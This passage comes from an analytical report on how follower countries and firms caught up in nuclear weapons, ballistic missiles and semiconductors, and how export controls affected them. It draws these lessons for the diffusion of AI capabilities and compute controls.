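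Mackenzie and Spinardi suggest in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that nuclear weapons could be "uninvented" if their designers retired without training successors. A country would then have to repeat much of the original work to reinvent the bomb. In the Nth Country Experiment, however, a few newcomers produced a credible design from published material, which limits how far this argument can go. Dennis concludes more modestly that missing know-how will probably not stop a project, but makes failures more common and success slower and more expensive.

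### Why later projects took longer

In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, the political scientist Hymans finds that later nuclear weapons projects were slower than earlier ones, although a growing published literature and better equipment would be expected to make them faster. He counts 17 countries that firmly decided to build a bomb.

| Projects started | Number | Succeeded | Average time to success |
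|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1970 | 7 | 7 | about 7 years |
| 1970 or later | 10 | 3 | about 17 years |

Iran's project was unresolved when Hymans published these figures in 2012, and the other six had ended without a weapon. The fall in the success rate is more reliable than the rise in the average time, which depends on three very different cases (5 years for South Africa, 18 for Pakistan and 29 for North Korea). Hymans also warns that the start and end dates of secret projects are uncertain, though other lists of projects have the same pattern.

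Hymans rejects the obvious technical explanations. Most of the later countries had run a research reactor before they tried to build a bomb, so they began with more nuclear experience than the pioneers. Money does not explain the pattern either. Iraq spent about a billion dollars in the 1980s and failed, and the unsuccessful countries began, on average, richer per person than the successful ones.

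In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, Hymans argues that management explains the difference between early and later nuclear projects. Scientists work well when their leaders respect their professional judgment, and badly when a ruler interferes, rewards loyalty and plays teams off against each other. Most early projects took place in states whose institutions protected technical work from such interference, while most later ones took place in states without that protection.

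China looks like an exception, since it built a nuclear weapon in nine years under Mao. Hymans credits Nie Rongzhen, the general in charge, who put expertise ahead of political loyalty and finished three years early. The Soviet Union had trained thousands of Chinese nuclear engineers and then withdrew its experts in 1960, but the project survived. On its original schedule, it would still have been under way when the Cultural Revolution sent many scientists to work on farms.

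By 1970, many of the states best able to build a bomb had either built one or decided not to. The countries still trying included Libya, Syria and North Korea. Building a bomb could therefore have become easier while the average project became slower, because weaker countries were attempting it. This is compatible with Hymans's explanation, since poor management was one of their weaknesses.

### Whether supply controls slowed the followers

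Export controls are another possible reason for the delays. From the 1950s, the United States based its nonproliferation policy largely on controlling access to sensitive technology, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. Hymans gives the treaty only limited credit for the delays. Its inspections were weak until the early 1990s, when inspectors discovered the size of Iraq's secret programme after the Gulf War, but projects had begun to take longer well before then.

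Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer and former US State Department adviser, makes a stronger case against supply controls. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he concludes that nearly every state could now develop the basic 1960s type of gas centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium, without foreign help or controlled materials. MIT News' *3 Questions* reports that he examined 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he found that 14 countries had succeeded with minimal technical resources and staff.

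Some American experts had foreseen this. A contractor for the US Atomic Energy Commission advised that a small secret centrifuge plant would not be very difficult to build, according to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*.

Kemp attributes the change to followers becoming more capable while centrifuge technology stayed the same. The machine tools and engineering skills needed to build a centrifuge were advanced in the 1950s but ordinary by the 1980s. Controls on the most advanced equipment lost their effect because countries no longer needed it.

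Kemp and Hymans seem to disagree about how hard it is to get a bomb mostly because they count different things. Many of Kemp's successes were technically strong countries, such as Italy and Sweden, that developed a centrifuge but never built a weapon. Hymans counts only countries that tried to build a weapon. Kemp also accepts that running a research programme is still hard, and names Libya and possibly Iraq as countries held back by their own institutions.

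He adds that technology controls can make such internal problems worse. A badly run project may lose years over a part it cannot buy, where a well-run one could design a substitute. Iraq bought much of what it needed from Western companies, but some purchases fell through, and by 1991 it still lacked enough skilled people to enrich uranium in quantity. Controls may therefore cause the longest delays for the followers that are least likely to succeed anyway.

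### Rockets from the V-2 to the intercontinental missile

Rockets require engines, guidance equipment, strong alloys and people who know how to make these work together, but no ingredient as scarce as fissile material. The first large ballistic missile was Germany's V-2, which flew successfully in October 1942 and could hit a target about 300 kilometres away. The table gives the lag for some of its followers and for two later advances.

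| Advance | First success | Follower | Follower's success | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large ballistic missile | Germany, 1942 | Soviet Union (copy of the V-2) | 1948 | 6 years |
| | | China (copy of a Soviet successor) | 1960 | 18 years |
| Intercontinental missile, full range | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States | 1958 | 1 year |
| | | China | 1980 | 23 years |
| Hydrogen-fuelled engine in flight | United States, 1963 | Europe | 1979 | 16 years |
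| | | China | 1984 | 20 years |
| | | Japan | 1986 | 23 years |
| | | India | 2014 | 50 years |

The R-1, the Soviet copy of the V-2, flew successfully in October 1948, less than two and a half years after the Soviet government set up its missile programme in May 1946. The Germans had needed about six years to develop the original. In nuclear weapons, by contrast, the Soviet and British copies took longer to develop than the American bomb.

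Unlike their nuclear colleagues, Soviet rocket engineers had captured missiles to take apart, German factories to study and German engineers to question. In October 1946, the Soviet authorities moved a group of these German engineers to the Soviet Union, most of them against their will. Even so, Soviet factories could not make many of the German alloys and rubber parts, so the designers had to find replacements.

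The best-known German engineers went to the United States. Wernher von Braun and more than 100 colleagues moved there after the war, and in the 1960s his team developed the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon. But Germans did not do most of the work on either country's first intercontinental missile. Sergei Korolev's team designed the Soviet R-7, which flew its full range in August 1957, after the Soviet government had sent nearly all the Germans home. The American company Convair developed the Atlas, which flew its full range in November 1958. The Germans helped most with reproducing what they had already built, and after that both countries had strong engineers of their own.

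The short lag between the two superpowers is little guide to how copying works, because each had begun its missile before the other's flew. China's lag was much longer. China's most famous recruit was Qian Xuesen, a leading rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology who had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In 1950, the American authorities accused Qian of communist sympathies and withdrew his security clearance. They kept him in the country until 1955, then let him leave for China at about the time China released captured American airmen.

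The five years were meant to make his knowledge out of date, as a non-compete clause does. They probably did so for specific secrets, but they did little to reduce his value as a teacher and organiser. China put him in charge of its new missile research institute in 1956, so the United States had in effect trained the head of a rival's programme and then sent him to China.

It is hard to say how much time Qian saved China, because the Soviet Union was also supplying sample missiles, drawings and advisers. China flew its copy of a Soviet missile in November 1960, a few months after the advisers had left. The first missile China designed itself failed in 1962 and succeeded in 1964. As with the bomb, Soviet help ended too late to stop a project that already had trained staff and a capable organisation.

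Later followers in rocketry were not generally faster. China's full-range intercontinental missile came 23 years after the Soviet one, and North Korea first tested a missile with intercontinental range in 2017, 60 years after the Soviet Union. As with nuclear weapons, many stronger countries could have built such missiles sooner but did not try.

### The Missile Technology Control Regime

In April 1987, the United States and six allies set up the Missile Technology Control Regime, a set of shared export rules, not a treaty. Its strictest limits apply to rockets that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. Members normally refuse to export such rockets or the factories to make them, and they judge sales of many components case by case.

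The rules cover space rockets too, because a rocket that can launch a satellite can usually be adapted to carry a warhead. The regime helped end some projects that depended on foreign suppliers, including Argentina's Condor II missile. It could not control sellers that had not joined, such as North Korea, which copied a Soviet short-range missile in the 1980s and sold its own versions to Iran and other countries.

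India's attempt to buy cryogenic rocket engines is one of the clearest cases of a country being denied a technology. These engines burn liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen, both of which must be kept extremely cold. They are efficient but difficult to build, and India's space agency wanted one for the upper stage of a rocket that could carry heavy satellites to high orbits. In 1991, it agreed to buy engines and the technology to make them from the Soviet space company Glavkosmos.

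The United States objected that the sale broke the regime's rules and imposed sanctions on both organisations in 1992. In July 1993, Russia gave way and agreed to sell India finished engines but not the technology. India began to develop its own version the following year.

India first flew its rocket in 2001, with a Russian engine. The first flight of an Indian-built cryogenic engine failed in April 2010, and a fuel leak stopped another attempt in August 2013. The engine worked in flight on 5 January 2014, more than 20 years after the denial.

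The denial delayed India by less than 20 years, because India would have needed some time even with Russian help. If Indian engineers could have built their own engine by 2000 with the promised drawings and training, the denial delayed them by 14 years. If they would still have run into many of the same problems and succeeded only in 2008, it delayed them by six. Both dates are illustrative, but even six years is far longer than any measured lag in AI.

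The delay did much less to limit India's missiles, which was the regime's main purpose. The cryogenic technology that the United States had denied India was valuable for launching satellites but of little use in missiles, which have to be ready to launch at short notice. Liquid hydrogen boils away too quickly to be left in the tank. India's long-range missiles burn solid fuel, and in 2012 it tested one with a range of more than 5,000 kilometres, nearly two years before its cryogenic engine worked.

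The denial also did not stop India from using such engines, because Russia sold it finished ones. India could launch satellites with engines it could not build itself, much as a customer can use a closed AI model without having its weights.

### What carries over to AI

Proof of success has much the same effect in both fields. It turned a modest Soviet research effort into a national priority, and Britain's test in 1952 helped persuade French leaders that a bomb was within their reach. The nuclear record also suggests that how a follower organises its work matters a great deal. Two AI developers with the same chips and published papers may progress at very different speeds if one lets its researchers make technical decisions and the other does not.

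Analysts could easily repeat these forecasting mistakes with AI. American analysts trusted a shortage they could measure and discounted signs that the Soviet Union had found other supplies. An analyst who counts only the advanced chips a country has bought legally could make the same error by overlooking rented and smuggled ones.

After receiving Fuchs's description of the bomb, the Soviet Union still needed four years of work to build one, whereas a thief can run stolen model weights almost at once. Stolen training methods are more like Fuchs's description, because the thief still has to train a model.

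Tacit knowledge is also a weaker barrier once someone has published a model's weights, because the weights are a finished product. Pakistan, by contrast, reportedly had a proven bomb design and still had to learn how to build from it. Using published weights for a difficult attack may still require other skills.

The largest difference from AI is in how the required resources change over time. A bomb still needs fissile material, and no advance in physics has reduced the amount year after year. Followers caught up mainly because their own industries improved. If a project requires a fixed amount of resources, ten times what a country has now, and the country's resources grow by 4% a year, it will have to wait 59 years. If the requirement instead falls tenfold every year, which is Anson Ho's best guess for the compute needed to train a model to a given level, the country will wait only one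 year even if its resources do not grow.

If the compute needed for a fixed AI capability fell tenfold a year, it would fall 10,000-fold in the four years that the Soviet Union took to copy the American bomb. At the slowest rate in Ho's range, it would fall 16-fold. A chip limit aimed at one AI capability would therefore soon be out of date, whereas nuclear inspectors can watch for much the same quantities of material for decades.

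## Catch-up in semiconductors

Semiconductors are the closest historical parallel to AI because a chipmaker, unlike a country building an atomic bomb, has to catch up with a frontier that keeps moving. For decades, the number of transistors (the tiny switches that do the calculating) on the best chips doubled about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law. At that pace, a follower five years behind makes chips with less than a fifth as many transistors as the leader's.

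The Soviet Union copied American chips and computers and stayed years behind. South Korea's Samsung started about ten years behind in memory chips and passed the leaders roughly a decade later. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, advanced quickly until it needed machines it could not buy.

### Soviet copies of American computers

The Soviet Union began close to the frontier in computing. Goodman (1979), in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*, dates the first Soviet stored-program electronic computer to 1951, two years after the first British one. But a transistor version of the Soviet military's main computer did not appear until late 1964, six years after the first large commercial transistor computer in the United States. Soviet leaders saw little use for computers outside science and engineering, and Goodman thinks the military could have had better ones sooner if it had pressed for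 them.

In 1967, the Soviet government decided to copy System/360, IBM's successful family of large computers. The CIA's *Advancing Soviet Technologies* (1987) reports that the copying took longer than IBM's original development. The Soviet models, called Ryad, reached their first users seven to eight years after the IBM models, according to the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985). Soviet engineers then copied System/370, IBM's next family, and were again seven to eight years behind, despite their experience of copying System/360.

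The table gives the CIA's estimates for 1984, which compare the dates when customers first received equivalent products.

| Product | American lead |
|---|---|
| Memory chips | 3–5 years |
| Microprocessors | 4–6 years |
| Minicomputers | 4–6 years |
| Large computers | 7–8 years |
| High-performance magnetic disks | about 10 years |

In *Chip War*, the historian Chris Miller argues that copying American chips kept the Soviet Union behind. He describes a Soviet student who brought a Texas Instruments chip home from Pennsylvania. The official in charge of Soviet microelectronics ordered engineers to copy it exactly. Engineers cannot start copying a chip until it exists, so if copying takes four years, the follower finishes at least four years behind. By then, the leader's newest chips have four times as many transistors. The CIA reached a similar conclusion in 1987, estimating that Soviet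 engineers needed at least three years to adapt an American chip and begin pilot production, which guaranteed the United States a lead at least that long.

Copying took so long because a finished chip reveals little about how to manufacture it. The CIA thought a Soviet team would need one to four years to work out the design of an American microprocessor, whereas a novice could copy a computer program immediately.

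Even a complete factory did not guarantee success. The Soviet Union bought one from Japan to make plated-wire memory, an early type that stored data in magnetised wires. The Japanese company handed it over in December 1976, the year it stopped making the product itself. The factory could make 120 million bits a year, but it made fewer than eight million in its first 18 months because Soviet metals were of poor quality.

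### Other reasons for the Soviet lag

Flamm (2024), reviewing Miller's *Chip War*, objects that the book overlooks the economics of chipmaking. A producer's costs fall as it makes more chips, because it learns what causes defects. Early producers therefore have an advantage over any follower, including companies in market economies that tried to copy quickly.

The CIA suspected that the Soviet Union made between a hundredth and a thousandth as many microprocessors as the non-communist world, which shipped over 60 million in 1983. If costs fall by 20% each time a producer's total output doubles, a producer with a hundredth of the leader's total output would have costs more than four times as high, and one with a thousandth about nine times as high. Miller also recognises the importance of volume, and told Freethink's *Why the USSR and China fell behind the US* that American chipmakers had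 a vast civilian market.

The Soviet lag also varied more than the two IBM copies suggest. From the early 1970s to the early 1980s, the Soviet Union obtained more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chipmaking equipment, much of it illegally. American officials estimated that this equipment had helped cut the Western lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6. The gains did not continue. The National Academies' *Evidence on the Acquisition of Sensitive Western Technology*, which covers the period through 1990, concludes that Soviet acquisitions had not reduced the West's overall lead, and puts the Soviet Union at least 5 to 10 years behind in most key technologies.

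This record suggests that equipment was the most valuable thing to deny, because a stolen machine could help Soviet engineers make many products, while a stolen chip helped them copy only one. But as chipmaking became more complex, they needed more kinds of foreign machines and materials, and Western governments tightened their controls.

The controls did much less to stop military production. Flamm cites CIA estimates that the Soviet Union imported enough equipment for its military needs, though at very high cost, while civilian industry suffered most. In the mid-1980s, the US National Security Agency found Soviet listening devices inside typewriters at the American embassy in Moscow. The devices dated from the mid-1970s and contained chips that were state of the art at that time. The CIA based its estimates of the Soviet lag on commercial products, so it may have overstated the lag for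 a few high-priority uses.

### Samsung's memory chips

Samsung entered the chip business in 1974 and in 1983 developed its first internationally competitive memory chip, a 64K DRAM (working memory that stored about 64,000 bits). The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Byung-chul's Final Battle, 64K DRAM Developed After 9 Years* reports that the chip cut Samsung's lag behind American and Japanese companies from ten years to four. The lags for the next three generations in the table come from *Reducing the Time Gap at Samsung Semiconductor* (2009).

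| Memory chip | Samsung's first working chip | Lag behind the leaders |
|---|---|---|
| 64K | 1983 | 4 years |
| 256K | 1984 | 2 years |
| 1M | 1986 | 1 year |
| 4M | 1988 | 6 months |
| 64M | 1992 | none |
| 256M | 1994 | none |

Samsung started by buying knowledge. Several large chipmakers refused to license their technology, but Micron, a small American company, sold Samsung the design of its 64K chip, and Sharp of Japan supplied production methods. The refusals had little effect once Samsung found willing sellers.

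People were at least as important as the licences. Samsung opened a laboratory in California and hired Korean engineers who had worked for American chipmakers and could explain choices that were not clear from the Micron design. South Korea was also training its own engineers. StatNano (2022) describes a university laboratory that began teaching chip engineering in 1975 and attracted many graduate students before the country had much of a chip industry to employ them.

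Samsung spent heavily to turn this knowledge into production. It built its 64K factory in six months, when two to three years was normal. When memory prices collapsed in 1985, it kept investing despite large losses, so it had new factories ready when demand recovered. This investment also helped Samsung overcome earlier producers' cost advantage, because it could gain experience only by making chips in large numbers.

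Starting with the 4M generation, the government brought Korean companies together with ETRI, a state research institute. ETRI describes the joint design and production technology, completed in February 1989, as a year behind Japan and the United States. The shorter gap of six months in the table refers to Samsung's own 1988 chip. The joint programme then moved on to the 16M and 64M chips, this time with the aim of leading the market.

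Accounts also differ about when Samsung took the lead. The Asia Business Daily's *The Key Figures Behind Korea's D-RAM Success* credits it with the world's first 64M chip in 1992, while *Reducing the Time Gap at Samsung Semiconductor* dates its leadership in design to the 256M chip of 1994. A working 256M chip was still years from the mass market. The Los Angeles Times (1994) expected computers to use such chips around 2000.

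A company can also be first to develop a chip without dominating its market. Shin (2015) gives an example from flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off. In the 2000s, Toshiba was quicker to develop new generations, but Samsung was quicker to mass-produce them and became the market leader.

### SMIC and the lithography controls

SMIC, like its larger Taiwanese rival TSMC, makes processors and other chips that its customers design. The industry names each generation of manufacturing process after a length in nanometres (nm), though that length no longer matches the size of any particular part of the chip. Smaller numbers mean more transistors in the same area.

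| Process | TSMC's first volume production | SMIC's equivalent | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 2011 | 2015 | 4 years |
| 16 or 14 nm | 2015 | 2019 | 4 years |
| 7 nm | 2018 | 2021 | 3 years |
| N6, an improved 7 nm | 2020 | 2025 | 5 years |

eeNews Europe reports that SMIC moved from 14 nm to 7 nm in two years, compared with three for TSMC and five for Samsung. Analysts who examined an SMIC chip found similarities with TSMC's process, according to TechInsights' *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment*.

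Engineers from rivals helped SMIC throughout its rise. In 2003, TSMC accused it of hiring more than 100 TSMC employees and obtaining trade secrets through them. SMIC agreed in 2009 to pay $200 million and hand over shares to settle the dispute. In 2017, it appointed Liang Mong Song as joint chief executive. He had been a senior researcher at TSMC and then worked for Samsung. By 2019, SMIC was producing 14 nm chips. Liang's experience probably saved a good deal of time, but SMIC could still buy most of the machines it needed. In October 2022, the United States barred its citizens and residents from supporting advanced Chinese chip factories without a licence.

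The main obstacle after 7 nm was lithography, the use of light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines for advanced chips use light with a wavelength of 193 nm, while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light, which can print much finer patterns in one exposure. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of EUV machines. It has never delivered one to China because the Dutch government, under American pressure, has not allowed it. The Dutch government has also required licences to export ASML's more advanced DUV machines since 2023.

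TSMC made its first 7 nm chips with DUV machines, so SMIC could follow a proven method with similar equipment. TSMC's later processes used EUV, but SMIC had to keep using DUV and print the finest layers in several exposures, which takes longer and gives each chip more chances to fail. Suppose a chip has 20 critical layers and each exposure spoils 1% of the chips. Then 82% of the chips survive with one exposure per layer, compared with 55% with three.

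SMIC has still made progress. Its newest known process, N+3, packs in transistors at least as densely as TSMC's N6, according to Tom's Hardware. SemiAnalysis took apart a Huawei phone processor made with N+3 and found that it performed about as well as those in the best Android phones of three years earlier, but was even further behind in energy efficiency. SemiAnalysis expects further progress without EUV, with each step adding cost and risk.

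Estimates of China's overall lag range widely. Evertiq reports that an American think tank put China five years behind in commercial manufacturing of advanced processors but only two in design. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan National Science Council believes China is 10 years behind TSMC* reports a Taiwanese official's estimate of ten years. The three-year figure for Huawei's phone chip is shorter partly because good design can offset some manufacturing weaknesses. The figure also leaves out cost and the number of chips SMIC can produce, which matter more to an AI developer that needs hundreds of thousands.

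Announcements can make the lag look shorter than it is. In 2025, rumours spread that a new Huawei laptop had a 5 nm processor from SMIC. Lapedus reports in *Can China Make 5nm Chips?* that TechInsights examined the processor and found that SMIC had used its older 7 nm process.

### China's position in late 2026

China can get around the controls by building its own lithography machines. Miller explains in Noahpinion's interview *Chris Miller, historian and author of "Chip War"* that smuggling EUV machines is close to impossible, because ASML makes only dozens of its advanced machines a year, moving one takes several aircraft, and ASML staff have to help run it.

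Copying an EUV machine is easier than inventing one, but Miller thinks the hardest part would be making the copy reliable. The machine has hundreds of thousands of components. If 100,000 of them each failed once a year, and any failure stopped the machine, it would stop about every five minutes. To run for a week between failures, each of those components would have to last about 1,900 years on average. ASML took three decades to develop EUV, working closely with the chipmakers that would use it.

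*Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reports that by August 2026, China had a prototype EUV machine that had not produced any chips. Chinese companies were aiming to build about five DUV machines a year, compared with ASML's 130. China was much stronger in the equipment that etches silicon and deposits thin layers on it.

In November, the Chinese lithography company SMEE announced that its machines for printing chips were moving into volume production, with more than 90% of their key components from Chinese suppliers (DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026)). Local sourcing would make it harder for foreign governments to block production of the machines, but it does not show how finely or reliably they print.

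Some Chinese companies are trying routes that TSMC did not take. Huawei is stacking layers of circuitry to fit more transistors into the same area. *Chinese chip start-up launches 8-inch production line pilot for 2D chips* (Jiang, 2026) reports that a Shanghai start-up is building chips from materials only a few atoms thick and hopes to match 5 nm chips without EUV by 2029. TSMC began producing 5 nm chips in 2020, so the start-up would be nine years behind even if it succeeded on schedule. The technology could be more valuable as the start of a separate line of development in which China would not depend on ASML.

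The controls have also helped SMIC by leaving Chinese customers with fewer foreign alternatives. SMIC's revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with 90.8% of sales in China (Ma 2026, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). Soviet chipmakers never had a civilian market of that size to pay for new factories and provide manufacturing experience.

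### Why Samsung caught up

Samsung could buy the same machines as its rivals and sell its chips worldwide. The Soviet Union could do neither freely. SMIC has a large market but lacks the most important machine. All three had good engineers and stolen or licensed designs to help them, so those advantages alone cannot explain why only Samsung caught up.

In the catch-up equation, the lag of a follower that only copies settles at 1/φ years, so Samsung needed more than copying to catch up. The Soviet copies of IBM's computers lagged by seven and a half years, which implies a φ of about 0.13. An AI developer that stays six months behind by copying alone has a φ of 2, about 15 times higher.

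Samsung's lag behind the leading chipmakers fell from four years in 1983 to six months in 1988. A company that only copied the leaders could also have narrowed the gap this much if it learned quickly enough, but it could never have passed them. Samsung did pass them, so by the early 1990s its own research must have been moving faster than theirs.

The leaders may also have slowed down. Miller says that Japanese chipmakers pursued market share over profit, and that hardly any made money. This would have left them with less to spend on new generations of chips just as Samsung was increasing its investment.

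SMIC's lag grew after 7 nm, as the equation predicts when a follower can no longer use what it learns from the leader. SMIC has no EUV machine, so knowing how TSMC uses EUV is of little help, and SMIC now has to rely more on its own research. One longer lag is not enough to show whether the increase will last.

SMIC also has a harder task than Samsung did with memory chips. Shin notes that memory chips require less design work than processors. They are also standard products, so customers can easily switch to a new supplier. The cost of entry has risen too. Flamm estimates that an advanced production line cost about $2 billion in 2001 and about $15 billion by 2024, while the number of companies at the frontier fell from roughly three dozen to three.
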